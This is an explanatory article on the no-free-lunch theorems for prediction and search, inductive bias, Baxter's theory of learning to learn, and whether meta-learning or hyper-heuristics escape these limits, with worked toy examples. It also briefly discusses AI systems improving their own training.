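# No-free-lunch theorems, task distributions and the limits of learning to learn

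## Tasks, inductive bias and learning to learn

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means using experience on many learning problems to improve how a system learns new ones. For example, a program has learned to learn if learning to recognise a thousand handwritten characters lets it learn the next one from fewer examples. Meta-learning is a subject within machine learning, and related ideas appeared earlier in statistics and psychology.

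Two theories from the 1990s bear on how much learning to learn can achieve. David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method beats another on average if every logically possible problem counts equally. Jonathan Baxter's theory of bias learning gives bounds on how many examples a learner can save when its problems have something in common.

### Why data never settle the unseen cases

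In a very small version of character recognition, an image is a three-by-three grid of black or white cells, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible images. A learner receives some images with their correct labels, "A" or "not A", and must label the rest. There are 2⁵¹² ways to label all the images. After the learner has received 100 different images with their labels, 2⁴¹² of these labelings, or about 10¹²⁴, agree with all 100. For each of the 412 remaining images, exactly half of those labelings assign "A" and half assign "not A". More examples reduce the number of labelings that agree with the data, but the split on each remaining image stays even until the learner receives that image's label.

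David Hume described the general difficulty in 1739. When we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because past loaves did, we presuppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument, nothing can support that presupposition. Logic alone cannot, because nature could change its course without contradiction, and neither can experience, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes the resemblance. Hume concluded that habit, not reasoning, leads us to expect heat when we see a flame. Philosophers still dispute whether he showed that such inferences lack justification, but a theory of learning machines needs only the narrower point that inferring unseen cases from seen ones requires something the data do not contain.

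Assuming in general terms that the future will resemble the past is also not enough. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which describes an object that is green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue. Someone who projects "green" expects emeralds observed after the date to be green, and someone who projects "grue" expects them to be blue. Both use the same evidence and the same form of inference, but they are disposed to carry forward different regularities.

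In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then widen. The term is not a criticism. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that the valid lesson of those theorems is that every method that maps data alone to conclusions must have such a bias.

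The simplest way to give a learner a bias is to restrict its hypothesis space, the set of answers it can give. In the toy problem, suppose the learner considers only answers that give an image and all its shifted copies the same label, where cells pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The 512 images then fall into 64 groups, most of them with nine members, and one labelled image determines the label of its whole group. The learner needs at most 64 well-chosen examples to label every image, instead of all 512.

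A learner that ignores shifts may need fewer examples, but it can never tell a comma from an apostrophe, however many examples it receives, because they are nearly the same mark at different heights. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) writes that the hypothesis space has to be large enough to contain a solution and small enough for a modest number of examples to identify it. He adds that choosing this space is often the hardest part of a machine learning problem, and that learning is often straightforward afterwards. Human experts usually make the choice, and their knowledge limits the result.

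### Tasks and environments

Whether ignoring shifts is a good bias depends on the problems the learner will face. Baxter makes this precise by distinguishing a single problem from the source of problems.

A task is a single learning problem. Telling the letter A from all other characters and telling B from all other characters are two different tasks. Formally, a task is a probability distribution *P* over pairs of an input (here an image) and its correct output (here "yes" or "no"). A hypothesis *h* is a rule that assigns an output to every input. In this yes-or-no case, its error er_P(h) is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a fresh pair from *P*. The learner has no access to *P* itself, only to a sample of pairs called the training set. It looks for a hypothesis that does well on this sample, and the aim is for that hypothesis to do well on fresh pairs too.

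An environment, or task distribution, is the probability distribution *Q* from which the learner's past and future tasks come. For character recognition, *Q* puts nearly all its weight on problems of distinguishing one character from the others, and for face recognition, on problems of distinguishing one person from everyone else. Baxter's other examples include spoken words, fingerprints, and the diagnosis of many diseases from the same set of pathology tests.

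With these two notions a bias acquires a score. The loss of a hypothesis space *H* on an environment is the error of the best hypothesis that *H* contains for each task, averaged over the tasks that *Q* generates:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\left[\,\inf_{h \in H} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\right]$$

The loss is small only if *H* contains a good answer to almost every task the learner is likely to meet. The space of all possible answers has the smallest loss because it leaves nothing out, but it gives the learner no help with unseen cases, so a useful space needs both a small loss and a small size.

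Baxter's running example is a preprocessing step for handwriting that removes small shifts, rotations and changes of size from each image. This helps with every character, because a slightly tilted or displaced letter is still the same letter. An engineer who knows this can build the step in by hand. There are probably other regularities across all characters that no engineer has noticed, and a learner that could find them would be useful.

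Engineers often treat letter recognition as one problem with 26 possible labels. Baxter splits it into many yes-or-no tasks because he wants to make claims about characters the learner has not yet seen. On his account, learning to learn requires improvement on future tasks, so tuning a bias to do better on a fixed list of tasks is ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis space.

### Learning the bias from many tasks

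An ordinary learner keeps its method fixed. It produces the same hypothesis each time it is given the same data, and, as Vilalta and Drissi point out in their survey of meta-learning, it extracts no knowledge across tasks. If it is learning to recognise letters, it needs as many examples for the hundredth letter as for the first. Learning to learn adds a higher-level process, the outer loop. The inner loop learns one task, such as recognising the letter D from labelled images. The outer loop works across tasks and changes the inner loop's method, for instance by changing the hypothesis space that the inner loop searches, so that later letters need fewer examples.

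The outer loop needs a variety of tasks. Suppose it can choose among three hypothesis spaces: all answers, the answers that ignore shifts, and the answers that ignore both shifts and left–right reversal. If the only task so far is recognising the letter A, the most restrictive space looks best, because a mirrored A is still an A and a smaller space needs fewer examples. But a mirrored B is not a B, so that space fails on the letter B. After a few more letters, the evidence favours the space that ignores only shifts. Baxter points out more generally that a bias learned from a single task is likely to be specific to that task.

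He and Peter Bartlett tested the idea on real Japanese characters. They trained a measure of distance between images on 400 characters, then kept it fixed and used it to learn 2,600 others. The distance measure is the bias here because it determines which images count as similar, and each new image takes the label of the known images nearest to it. The experiment matches the formal picture closely, but generalising from it requires caution. Both sets of characters belong to the same writing system, so it was safe to assume that the old and new tasks shared an environment.

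A learner that finds its own bias still does not escape Hume's problem of induction. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter from 1998, explains that the outer loop can choose only among the biases its designer made available. He calls the limits on that choice the hyper-bias. For example, a learner might look for a small set of features, meaning quantities computed from the image, such as the number of strokes or the slant, from which a simple rule can identify any character. If no small set of features works in its environment, every set the outer loop finds will be poor. Learning the bias still helps, because a hyper-bias can be much weaker than a bias. The designer only has to guess that some small set of features exists, which is far easier than naming them.

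The choice of environment is also an assumption. An outer loop that has learned from the alphabet to ignore vertical shifts would do badly on musical notation, where a note's height on the staff is most of its meaning. This problem could not have been detected from the data on letters.

The idea has several origins. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described how animals that had solved many problems of one kind became quicker at new ones. In statistics, Baxter identifies hierarchical Bayesian methods as the earliest approaches, citing work from 1980 onwards. A Bayesian statistician expresses a bias as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the candidate answers before any data arrive. A hierarchical Bayesian treats the prior itself as unknown and estimates it from many related problems, which is effectively an outer loop.

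Machine learning researchers came to the question through programs that could not express what they needed to learn. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) proposed a framework for automatically extending a program's fixed language for describing concepts when it could not describe a new one. Later in the decade Larry Rendell and colleagues built a system that chose a learning algorithm for each new problem. In 1995 Sebastian Thrun compared several methods for learning a stream of object-recognition tasks and found that all of them generalised more accurately from less data by carrying over knowledge from earlier tasks. The field became established when Thrun and Pratt (1997) collected its main approaches, including a chapter by Baxter, in *Learning to Learn* and asked whether programs that learn how to learn were feasible and useful.

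### Nested improvement loops

In a nested improvement loop, one process improves another process that itself improves performance. The simplest case is an outer loop that improves an inner loop. Evolution is the standard natural example, because selection changes the genes that shape how an animal's brain learns during its life. This inspired Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 programs, in which an evolutionary process improves the method of evolution, with the possibility of further levels above that.

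The current case that attracts the most attention is the use of AI systems to build AI systems. Training a language model is already a process of improvement, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers step by step until the model's predictions fit the data. A company can now assign an existing model to improve the training program. The model may rewrite slow code, change the schedule for adjusting the numbers, or select different training data. If the change works, the next training run produces a better model with the same amount of computation, and the company can give the programming job to that model, so the next round starts with a stronger programmer.

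In these terms, the training run is the inner loop and the series of changes to the training program is the outer loop. The terms fit less closely here than with the alphabet. A task might be one engineering problem, such as shortening a particular run, or one of the skills the finished model has to acquire. Nobody can write down the distribution *Q* that next year's engineering problems or uses of the model will come from.

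Learning to learn helps only when tasks share structure. If each character followed its own arbitrary rule, learning a hundred characters would not help a learner with the next one. An AI programmer that improves training methods seems to depend on something similar, since a change that helped in past runs is worth keeping only if future runs resemble them in the relevant respect. Does that dependence limit how much nested improvement loops can speed up progress on open-ended real-world problems?

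The inference from one to the other has gaps. Baxter counts the examples saved per task and leaves out computing time, whereas people who worry about or hope for rapid AI progress are usually thinking of elapsed time. A training program that runs twice as fast saves time on every task, whether or not the tasks have anything in common. Baxter also cautions that his models concern supervised learning, in which the learner receives correct answers, and have little bearing on learning by trial and reward. Even where his theory applies, the size of the saving depends on how much structure the tasks share, which is an empirical question.

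## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The two main no-free-lunch theorems concern prediction and search. In prediction, a learner receives some labelled inputs and must label the others. In search, an algorithm tries candidate solutions one at a time to find a good one. In both cases, every method has the same average performance over all possible problems, but the theorems use different measures of performance and hold under different conditions.

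### Accuracy on unseen inputs

*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of bad performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many tasks on which A has the lower error as tasks on which B does.

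Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple exact version. Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of labels. A task is a function *f* that gives each input its one correct label, so there are |Y|^|X| tasks. A learner *A* receives the correct labels for a training set *X_m* and must label all the remaining inputs. Its loss *L_A(f, X_m)* is the share of those remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. Then for every learner and every training set,

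$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f} L_A(f, X_m) = 1-\frac{1}{|Y|}$$

With two labels the average loss is one half. With 26 letters as labels it is 25/26, the same as for blind guessing.

The proof uses the counting argument from the nine-cell images, then takes an average. Among the tasks that agree with the training labels, each of the |Y| labels is correct equally often for any one unseen input. The learner gets the same data in all of these tasks, so it gives the same answer, and its average error on that input is 1 − 1/|Y|. This holds for every unseen input and every possible set of training labels, so averaging over them gives the same value.

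Wolpert's own theorem is more general. It covers tasks in which the same input can receive different labels on different occasions, and it allows some unseen inputs to count for more than others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result as an equation between any two algorithms, given the data *d* that both have received:

$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

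Here Φ is the expected loss on inputs outside the training set, which he calls off-training-set error. The equality holds for each training set separately, so no learner can gain an advantage by doing better on certain kinds of training data.

The result depends on how mistakes are scored. Wolpert (1995) notes that it holds for measures such as zero-one loss, which counts a label as right or wrong, and fails for others such as quadratic loss, which squares the distance between the guess and the truth. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and a learner may answer with any number from 0 to 1. A learner that always answers ½ has a squared error of ¼ on every input. One that answers only 0 or 1 is wrong half the time on average over all tasks, so its average squared error is ½. Cautious answers therefore do better under quadratic loss even when all tasks are equally likely, although this advantage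 does not come from learning from the data.

### Sixteen tasks in full

The smallest interesting case has four inputs in a fixed order and two labels, 0 and 1. Each of the 2⁴ = 16 tasks can be written as a string of four labels. For example, 0011 is the task in which inputs 1 and 2 have label 0 and inputs 3 and 4 have label 1. The learner receives the labels of inputs 1 and 4 and must predict those of inputs 2 and 3.

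Suppose a learner is biased towards tasks in which labels switch at most once along the order, and only from 0 to 1. A medical test has this form if everyone above some unknown reading has the disease. Five tasks fit the assumption: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. If both ends have label 0, the learner predicts 0 for both middle inputs, and if both ends have label 1, it predicts 1. If the ends are 0 and 1, three of the five tasks remain possible, and the best prediction is 0 for input 2 and 1 for input 3. The ends 1 and 0 contradict the assumption, so the learner's predictions there are arbitrary, say 1 and 0.

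The table gives its accuracy on inputs 2 and 3 for all sixteen tasks, with the five that fit the assumption in bold.

| Labels of inputs 1 and 4 | Prediction for inputs 2 and 3 | Truth is 0, 0 | Truth is 0, 1 | Truth is 1, 0 | Truth is 1, 1 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | **100%** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | **50%** | **100%** | 0% | **50%** | 50% |
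| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | **100%** | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The learner averages 80% on the five tasks that fit its assumption and 4/11, or about 36%, on the other eleven, so it averages 50% over all sixteen. This is an example of Schaffer's conservation law. The learner averages 30 percentage points above chance on the five tasks and about 13.6 points below chance on the eleven, so its total gain and total loss are both 150 points.

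Changing the predictions moves these gains and losses to other tasks but cannot change the total, because in each row of the table every possible pair of predictions scores 100% once, 50% twice and 0% once. For example, a learner that always predicts the opposite averages 20% on the five tasks and about 64% on the other eleven.

The theorem holds only if accuracy is measured on unseen inputs. If accuracy covered all four inputs, a learner that memorised the two labels it received would average 75%, because it would get those two inputs right and, on average, one of the other two. A learner that ignored the labels would average 50%. The difference comes entirely from memorising, and the theorem concerns only what a learner does beyond that.

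### Values found by search

A search problem starts with no labelled examples. A baker looking for the best oven setting, for instance, tries one setting, scores the loaf, and uses the score to choose the next. Formally, the problem is a function *f* that assigns each candidate in a finite set *X* a value from a finite set *Y*. An algorithm picks the next candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their values.

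Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that averaging over all such functions removes every difference between algorithms. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, let *Y(f, m, a)* be the sequence of values that algorithm *a* finds in its first *m* trials on problem *f*. A performance measure *c* turns this sequence into a score, such as the best value so far. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m*, any measure *c* and any score *k*,

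$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

The symbol δ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which an algorithm gets the score *k*. The theorem therefore proves that every algorithm has the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. For example, an algorithm that moves towards better values has the same distribution of scores as one that moves towards worse values.

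The proof is by induction on the number of trials. Whichever candidate the algorithm tries first, each possible value there occurs in the same number of problems, |Y|^(|X|−1). Now suppose that every sequence of *m* values arises from the same number of problems. The values found so far determine which untried candidate comes next. Among the problems that produce those values, each possible value at the next candidate occurs equally often. Those problems therefore split into |Y| equal groups, and every sequence of *m* + 1 values also arises from the same number of problems. After |X| trials, each possible sequence comes from exactly one problem. In the four-input example, an algorithm that always tries the inputs from left to right and one that chooses each input based on the values found so far both produce each of the sixteen strings once.

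This equality also gives the average length of a search. Igel and Toussaint report that if *n* of the |X| candidates are good solutions and all placements of them are equally likely, any algorithm needs on average (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) trials to find one. With one good candidate among four, this is 2.5 trials, and with one among a million, it is about 500,000.

Wolpert and Macready count only distinct trials. Many practical algorithms return to candidates they have already tried, so counting every trial would put them at a disadvantage. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit candidates break the condition the theorem needs. Wolpert and Macready also leave out methods such as branch and bound, which evaluate partly built solutions and so have more information than the values of complete candidates. The theorem does cover algorithms that make random choices.

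Another theorem in the same paper covers problems that change between trials. Wolpert and Macready average over all one-to-one ways of turning each problem into another, and again find no difference between algorithms once they leave out the first value each algorithm samples. The changes must be one-to-one because otherwise the problems could end up concentrated in a group that suits some algorithms better than others.

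### When all search algorithms are equal

The search theorem holds for the average over all functions, but it also holds for some smaller sets. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that for every problem in the set, the set also contains every problem made by rearranging the same values among the candidates. For example, a closed set that contains 0001 must also contain 0010, 0100 and 1000.

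The five tasks with at most one switch from 0 to 1 do not form a closed set, and some algorithms do better than others on them. All of these tasks except 0000 contain a 1. An algorithm that searches those four for a 1 finds one on the first trial every time if it starts at input 4. If it starts at input 1 and moves right, it needs four, three, two or one trials, an average of 2.5.

How many sets are closed? For four inputs and two values, moving values around never changes the number of 1s, and it can turn any string into any other with the same number. The sixteen problems therefore fall into five classes, with one, four, six, four and one members. A closed set must contain each class entirely or not at all, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets among 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets, or about one in 2,100. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results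 Hold*, prove the general formula by the same argument. The number of non-empty closed sets is

$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1$$

out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets. With eight inputs instead of four there are 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷.

This count alone does not show that the sets people care about are not closed, because nobody picks a set of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint raise this objection and add a structural argument. In many problems some candidates are neighbours, such as oven settings one degree apart, and there may be a limit on how much the value can change between neighbours. If every problem in a set obeys such a limit, and the limit is smaller than the largest difference between two values within a single problem in the set, the set cannot be closed. Rearranging the values of the problem with that largest difference, so that its two extreme values fall on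 neighbouring candidates, produces a problem that breaks the limit and is therefore outside the set.

Igel and Toussaint show that with arbitrary probabilities, all algorithms perform equally if and only if problems in the same class have the same probability. In the four-input example, each string with a single 1 can be a hundred times as likely as each string with two, and still no algorithm has an advantage. But if 0001 has probability 0.3 and 1000 has probability 0.1, the order in which an algorithm tries the inputs can matter. If the score is 1 for finding the values 0, 0, 0, 1 in that order and 0 otherwise, an algorithm that tries the inputs from left to right averages 0.3, and one that tries them from right to left averages 0.1. In general, fifteen probabilities can be chosen freely, but the condition leaves only four, so a distribution drawn at random satisfies it with probability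 zero.

If the condition fails, at least two algorithms must differ on some performance measure, but the difference may be slight, and the failure alone doesn't show which algorithm is better. Wolpert and Macready emphasise that knowing a distribution has structure, without knowing what the structure is, gives no reason to prefer any algorithm. Wolpert proves a matching theorem that averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of over all problems. By symmetry, each problem has the same average probability, so all algorithms again have the same average performance. Almost every distribution favours some algorithms over others, but the favoured algorithms differ from one distribution to the next, and the advantages cancel.

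Closure under permutation guarantees that all search algorithms perform equally on average, but it does not guarantee this for prediction. For example, the four strings with exactly one 1 form a closed set. The learner that receives the labels of inputs 1 and 4 nevertheless has an average accuracy of 75% on these tasks if it always predicts 0, and 25% if it always predicts 1.

### The worst-case version

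Textbooks often give the name "no-free-lunch theorem" to a different result: for tasks with two labels, every learner fails on some task where another learner succeeds. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) quotes this theorem from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David as his example of an "absolute" result, which he distinguishes from results that depend on how one weights the possible situations.

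The average result also implies that, for any learner that sees too few labels, there is a task on which it does badly and another learner succeeds. Suppose the 512 images of the nine-cell grid are equally likely, and a learner receives labels for at most half of them. Averaged over all tasks, it mislabels half of the remaining images, so its average error over all 512 images is at least ¼. Its error on at least one task must be as high as this average or higher. A learner that always gives the correct labels for that task, whatever data it receives, makes no errors on it.

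The worst-case theorem assigns no probabilities to tasks, so it holds even if some tasks are more likely than others. For the same reason, it doesn't show how common the bad tasks are or whether the learner will ever meet one. In the four-input example, the learner gets both middle labels wrong on 0110, but a doctor whose patients' results always switch at a single threshold would never face that task.

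The theorem applies to a learner whose bias is already fixed. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) uses this to explain why the theorem is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory. A common general recipe is to choose any suitable hypothesis space and then pick the answer in it that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best answer in the chosen space, but no theorem guarantees that this best answer is any good.

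The space must also be small in the sense that its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the space's answers can label in every possible way. It is one for the five answers with at most one switch from 0 to 1, because none of them labels an input 1 and a later input 0. The textbook uses the no-free-lunch theorem in its proof that learning requires a finite VC dimension.

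Belot's own results concern a learner that reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each next digit. He counts the learner as successful if from some point on it makes no mistakes. The digits before that point and the learner's method then determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so any method succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. He also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no learning machine is best, because for any machine one can construct a regularity it cannot extrapolate, and then build another machine that extrapolates this regularity and everything the original could.

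### What does not follow

None of these theorems implies that all learners perform equally well in a particular environment. Suppose the five tasks with at most one switch from 0 to 1 share a total probability *p* equally, and the other eleven share the rest equally. The learner with the matching bias then has an expected accuracy of 0.8*p* + (4/11)(1 − *p*). This exceeds 50% when *p* exceeds 5/16, the share these tasks have in the uniform average. At *p* = ½ it is about 58%. Wolpert and Macready describe the same relation geometrically for search. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems, and the uniform distribution is equally aligned with every algorithm.

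*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, an early response to Schaffer, accepts the conservation law as true but argues that adding up performance without regard to how often each task occurs is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert does not claim that the universe is like that. In his 2020 chapter he writes that the theorems in no sense advocate a uniform distribution, which is a tool for proving results about other distributions.

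The theorems are compatible with the many proofs in learning theory that a rule which is often wrong is unlikely to fit many random examples. Take one fixed rule for the nine-cell images and any task on which it is wrong for half of them. The chance that it agrees with 100 randomly chosen images is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. This does not imply that a rule which has agreed with 100 images is probably right about the others. Under the uniform average, the rule agrees with the labels of 100 given images in only one of every 2¹⁰⁰ tasks, and in those tasks it is still wrong on half of the remaining images on average. A good fit is then a coincidence, and treating it as evidence requires assuming that tasks which the rule fits are more common than they are under the uniform average.

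The theorems also do not rule out a good general-purpose learner. Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform average with one that gives more weight to tasks whose labels a short computer program can produce. They prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half, provided there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set. They call this result "extremely weak", but it shows that a general preference for simplicity can give a learner an advantage over guessing without favouring any one subject. Wolpert replies that such work assumes a particular distribution over problems, which is consistent with his theorems. The two positions are compatible because tasks with short descriptions are a tiny part of the uniform average. Of all the ways to label 512 images, fewer than one in a thousand have a description even 10 bits shorter than the full list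 of labels. A learner can therefore do well on simple tasks of every kind and still average 50% over all tasks.

Even a learner with a suitable preference for simplicity can fail if its training data are badly chosen. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings in order, and the correct label is the first digit. If the training set is the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all the remaining strings. If the training strings are chosen at random, the simplest rule that fits them is very likely to be the correct one.

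Two algorithms can also have equal averages when one sometimes beats the other by a wide margin and never loses by as much. Wolpert and Macready construct two search algorithms for problems with three candidates and three values, and score them from 0 to 2. On one problem the first algorithm scores 0 and the second scores 2, but the reverse never happens. Smaller differences in the other direction make the averages equal, so someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses might still prefer one of the two.

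Finally, Wolpert and Macready exclude performance measures such as clock time from their results. Two search algorithms that need the same number of trials can take very different amounts of time to choose each trial, and the theorems allow one of them to be faster on every problem.

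## No-free-lunch results when the learner itself is chosen or learned

People who build learning systems usually try several learners and keep the one that works best, or write a program that improves its own method as it meets more tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to these systems. The outer loop chooses or improves the learner, the inner loop runs it, and together they turn data into predictions, so they count as a single learner. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this a "meta-level no-free-lunch", since any procedure for choosing procedures "is itself a procedure". An outer loop therefore gains nothing when performance is averaged uniformly over all tasks. Under other assumptions, the gain depends on how past evidence relates to future tasks.

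### Choosing a learner by cross-validation

Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learners, trains each candidate on part of the training data and counts its errors on the rest. After repeating this with other parts held out, it keeps the candidate with the fewest errors. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, compares this with science, where researchers prefer the theory that best predicts experiments not used to build it. He also defines "anti-cross-validation", which follows the same steps but keeps the candidate with the most errors. Both methods turn a training set into predictions, so with two labels both mislabel half of the unseen inputs on average over all tasks.

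Wolpert illustrates this with two candidates. The majority learner gives every unseen input the label that was more common in the training set, and the anti-majority learner gives it the less common one. Suppose we use these candidates in the four-input example, and inputs 1 and 4 both have label 0. When cross-validation hides either label, the majority learner predicts it correctly and the anti-majority learner does not. Cross-validation therefore keeps the majority learner and predicts 0 for inputs 2 and 3, while anti-cross-validation predicts 1 for both. Cross-validation is always right if the only possible tasks are 0000 and 1111, but if they are 0110 and 1001, it is always wrong and anti-cross-validation is always right. Wolpert argues this way against the claim that a good method of choosing learners will succeed in any world where some method does.

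Cross-validation has a guarantee when the hidden examples and the future ones come at random from the same source. Suppose 16 learners each produce a rule, and we choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on 1,000 hidden examples. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule's error rate on those examples is within 6 percentage points of its true error rate, so the chosen rule's true error rate is within 12 points of the best of the 16. But if all tasks are equally likely and there are far more inputs than examples, all 16 rules are wrong about half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the preference for cross-validation in these relative terms, and they deny that it needs a general assumption that the world is friendly to induction.

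### Learning from past tasks

Cross-validation uses data from a single task, whereas learning to learn uses earlier tasks. In the four-input example, suppose the learner sees all four labels of every past task, but again sees only the labels of inputs 1 and 4 for a new task. A simple outer loop finds the past tasks with the same labels at inputs 1 and 4 as the new task. For each middle input, it predicts the label that was more common in those tasks, and it guesses at random if there is a tie or no such task.

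The table gives the expected accuracy of this outer loop on a new task under three assumptions about where tasks come from.

| Assumption | No past tasks | 1 past task | 10 past tasks | Unlimited past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is equally likely to be any of the sixteen | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task is equally likely to be any of the five with at most one switch, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 56% | 74% | 80% |
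| All tasks come from one fixed environment, and all environments have equal weight | 50% | 53% | 61% | 69% |

In the top row, all sequences of tasks are equally likely. A sequence of ten tasks is then one large task with forty inputs, and the theorem applies to it. Past tasks, however many there are, give no information about the next one.

With only five possible tasks, the outer loop gradually learns which middle labels go with which end labels. Its accuracy cannot exceed 80%, the average accuracy of a learner that starts with the matching bias, because three of the tasks have end labels 0 and 1, and even a learner that knows the environment perfectly needs another label from the new task to tell them apart.

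In the bottom row, the environment is a list of sixteen probabilities that add up to one, and every such list has equal weight. Before the learner has seen any tasks, each task has probability 1/16 of coming next. After it has seen 0011 once, environments in which 0011 is common become more credible, and the probability that 0011 occurs again rises to 2/17. It is as if each of the sixteen tasks started with one count and each observed task added another, so 0011 has two counts out of seventeen. The other fifteen tasks fall to 1/17 each. When every list has equal weight, the simple outer loop is also the best possible learner.

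This result is consistent with Wolpert's theorem that all algorithms remain equal after averaging over all distributions of problems, because the two averages include different distributions. Wolpert's average, applied to a sequence of tasks, includes every distribution over whole sequences, and nearly all of these have no fixed environment. The bottom row includes only those in which each task comes independently from the same environment. If a new environment were drawn at random before every task, the probability that 0011 occurs again would return to 1/16. The gain therefore comes from the assumption that the environment stays the same, which is a hyper-bias in Baxter's sense.

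Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost argued in a 2005 workshop paper that the no-free-lunch theorem is not a "show-stopper" for meta-learning. They rely on what they call the "weak assumption of machine learning", that the process which supplies learning problems does not make all of them equally likely. *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about Provost's talk on the subject, concludes that researchers must find out by experiment which learners do well on the problems people actually meet. The post also warns that success on the last 100 problems may not predict success on the next one.

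The weak assumption is not quite enough. Suppose the first task is certain to be 0011 but every later task is equally likely to be any of the sixteen. The problems are then not all equally likely, but the first still does not help with the others. Meta-learning also needs the departure from uniformity to persist across tasks, as it does in the lower two rows of the table. Liu and Guyon (2021) assume this in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, where all tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They ask when a program that recommends algorithms can, "in some sense", defeat the theorem.

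### Searching for a search method

Hyper-heuristics are methods that search for search methods. A scheduling program, for example, might try several rules of thumb for ordering jobs and keep the one that gives the shortest schedule. *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists* (Poli and Graff, 2009) proves that some hyper-heuristics are better than others "in some practical situations".

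This can happen because the scores of different search methods are linked. By the closure condition, all hyper-heuristics perform equally on a set of equally likely problems only if rearranging the scores among the search methods always gives scores that some problem in the set produces. For example, there are four problems in which exactly one of four inputs has the value 1, and three search methods each have two trials to find that input. Method A tries input 1 and then input 2, method B tries input 2 and then input 1, and method C tries input 4 and then input 3. Each method succeeds on half of the problems. But A and B always succeed or fail together, so swapping B's score with C's gives scores that no problem produces, and the closure condition fails. A hyper-heuristic that tries A and then C always finds a method that works, while one that tries A and then B does so on only half of the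 problems.

This advantage does not contradict the theorem for ordinary search, which counts only distinct trials. Trying A and then C examines four different inputs, while trying A and then B examines the same two inputs twice. The free lunch at the upper level comes from counting search methods instead of the inputs they examine. It may be useful in practice, but it does not make any single search method better on average.

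A similar link exists when a program searches for other programs. Two programs that give the same outputs on the available data always have the same score, even if their code differs. Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009), in *Free lunches for function and program induction*, report free lunches for various practical problems of this kind, but they describe the conditions for a free lunch as "extremely restrictive" when the task is to fit a function to a set of data points.

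In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) claim that finding a good search method is at least as difficult as the original search. Robert Marks is an engineer at Baylor University. William Dembski is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does.

They compare the probability *q* that a search reaches its target with the probability *p* that a blind guess does. The logarithm of *q*/*p* is the search's "active information". In one of their examples, the target is a single square in a four-by-four grid, so *p* is 1/16. The searcher knows that the right search picks at random from either the rightmost four squares or the bottom twelve, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the target is in the bottom right corner, *q* is 1/6, and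 the search has about 1.4 bits of active information. If the target is in the bottom left corner, *q* is 1/24, and the active information is negative.

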